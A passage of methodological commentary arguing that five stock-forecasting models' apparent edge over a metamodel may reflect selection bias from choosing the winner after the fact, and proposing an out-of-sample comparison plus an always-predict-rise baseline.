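Luck alone could produce a gap of this size. Each test period has about 750 days, so a model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If five models had equal skill and independent results, the highest scorer would average about 2.1 points above their shared true accuracy. The window winners averaged 52.66%, also 2.1 points above the five-model average. The models' results were probably correlated, which would reduce the effect of luck, and some models may have had more skill than others. Still, most of the metamodel's apparent deficit could come from comparing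 it with a winner chosen after the results were known.

A fairer test would pick the model that performed best in earlier windows, then compare its accuracy in the next window with the metamodel's. It should also include a baseline that always predicts a rise. Share prices rise on slightly more than half of days, so this baseline might beat all six.
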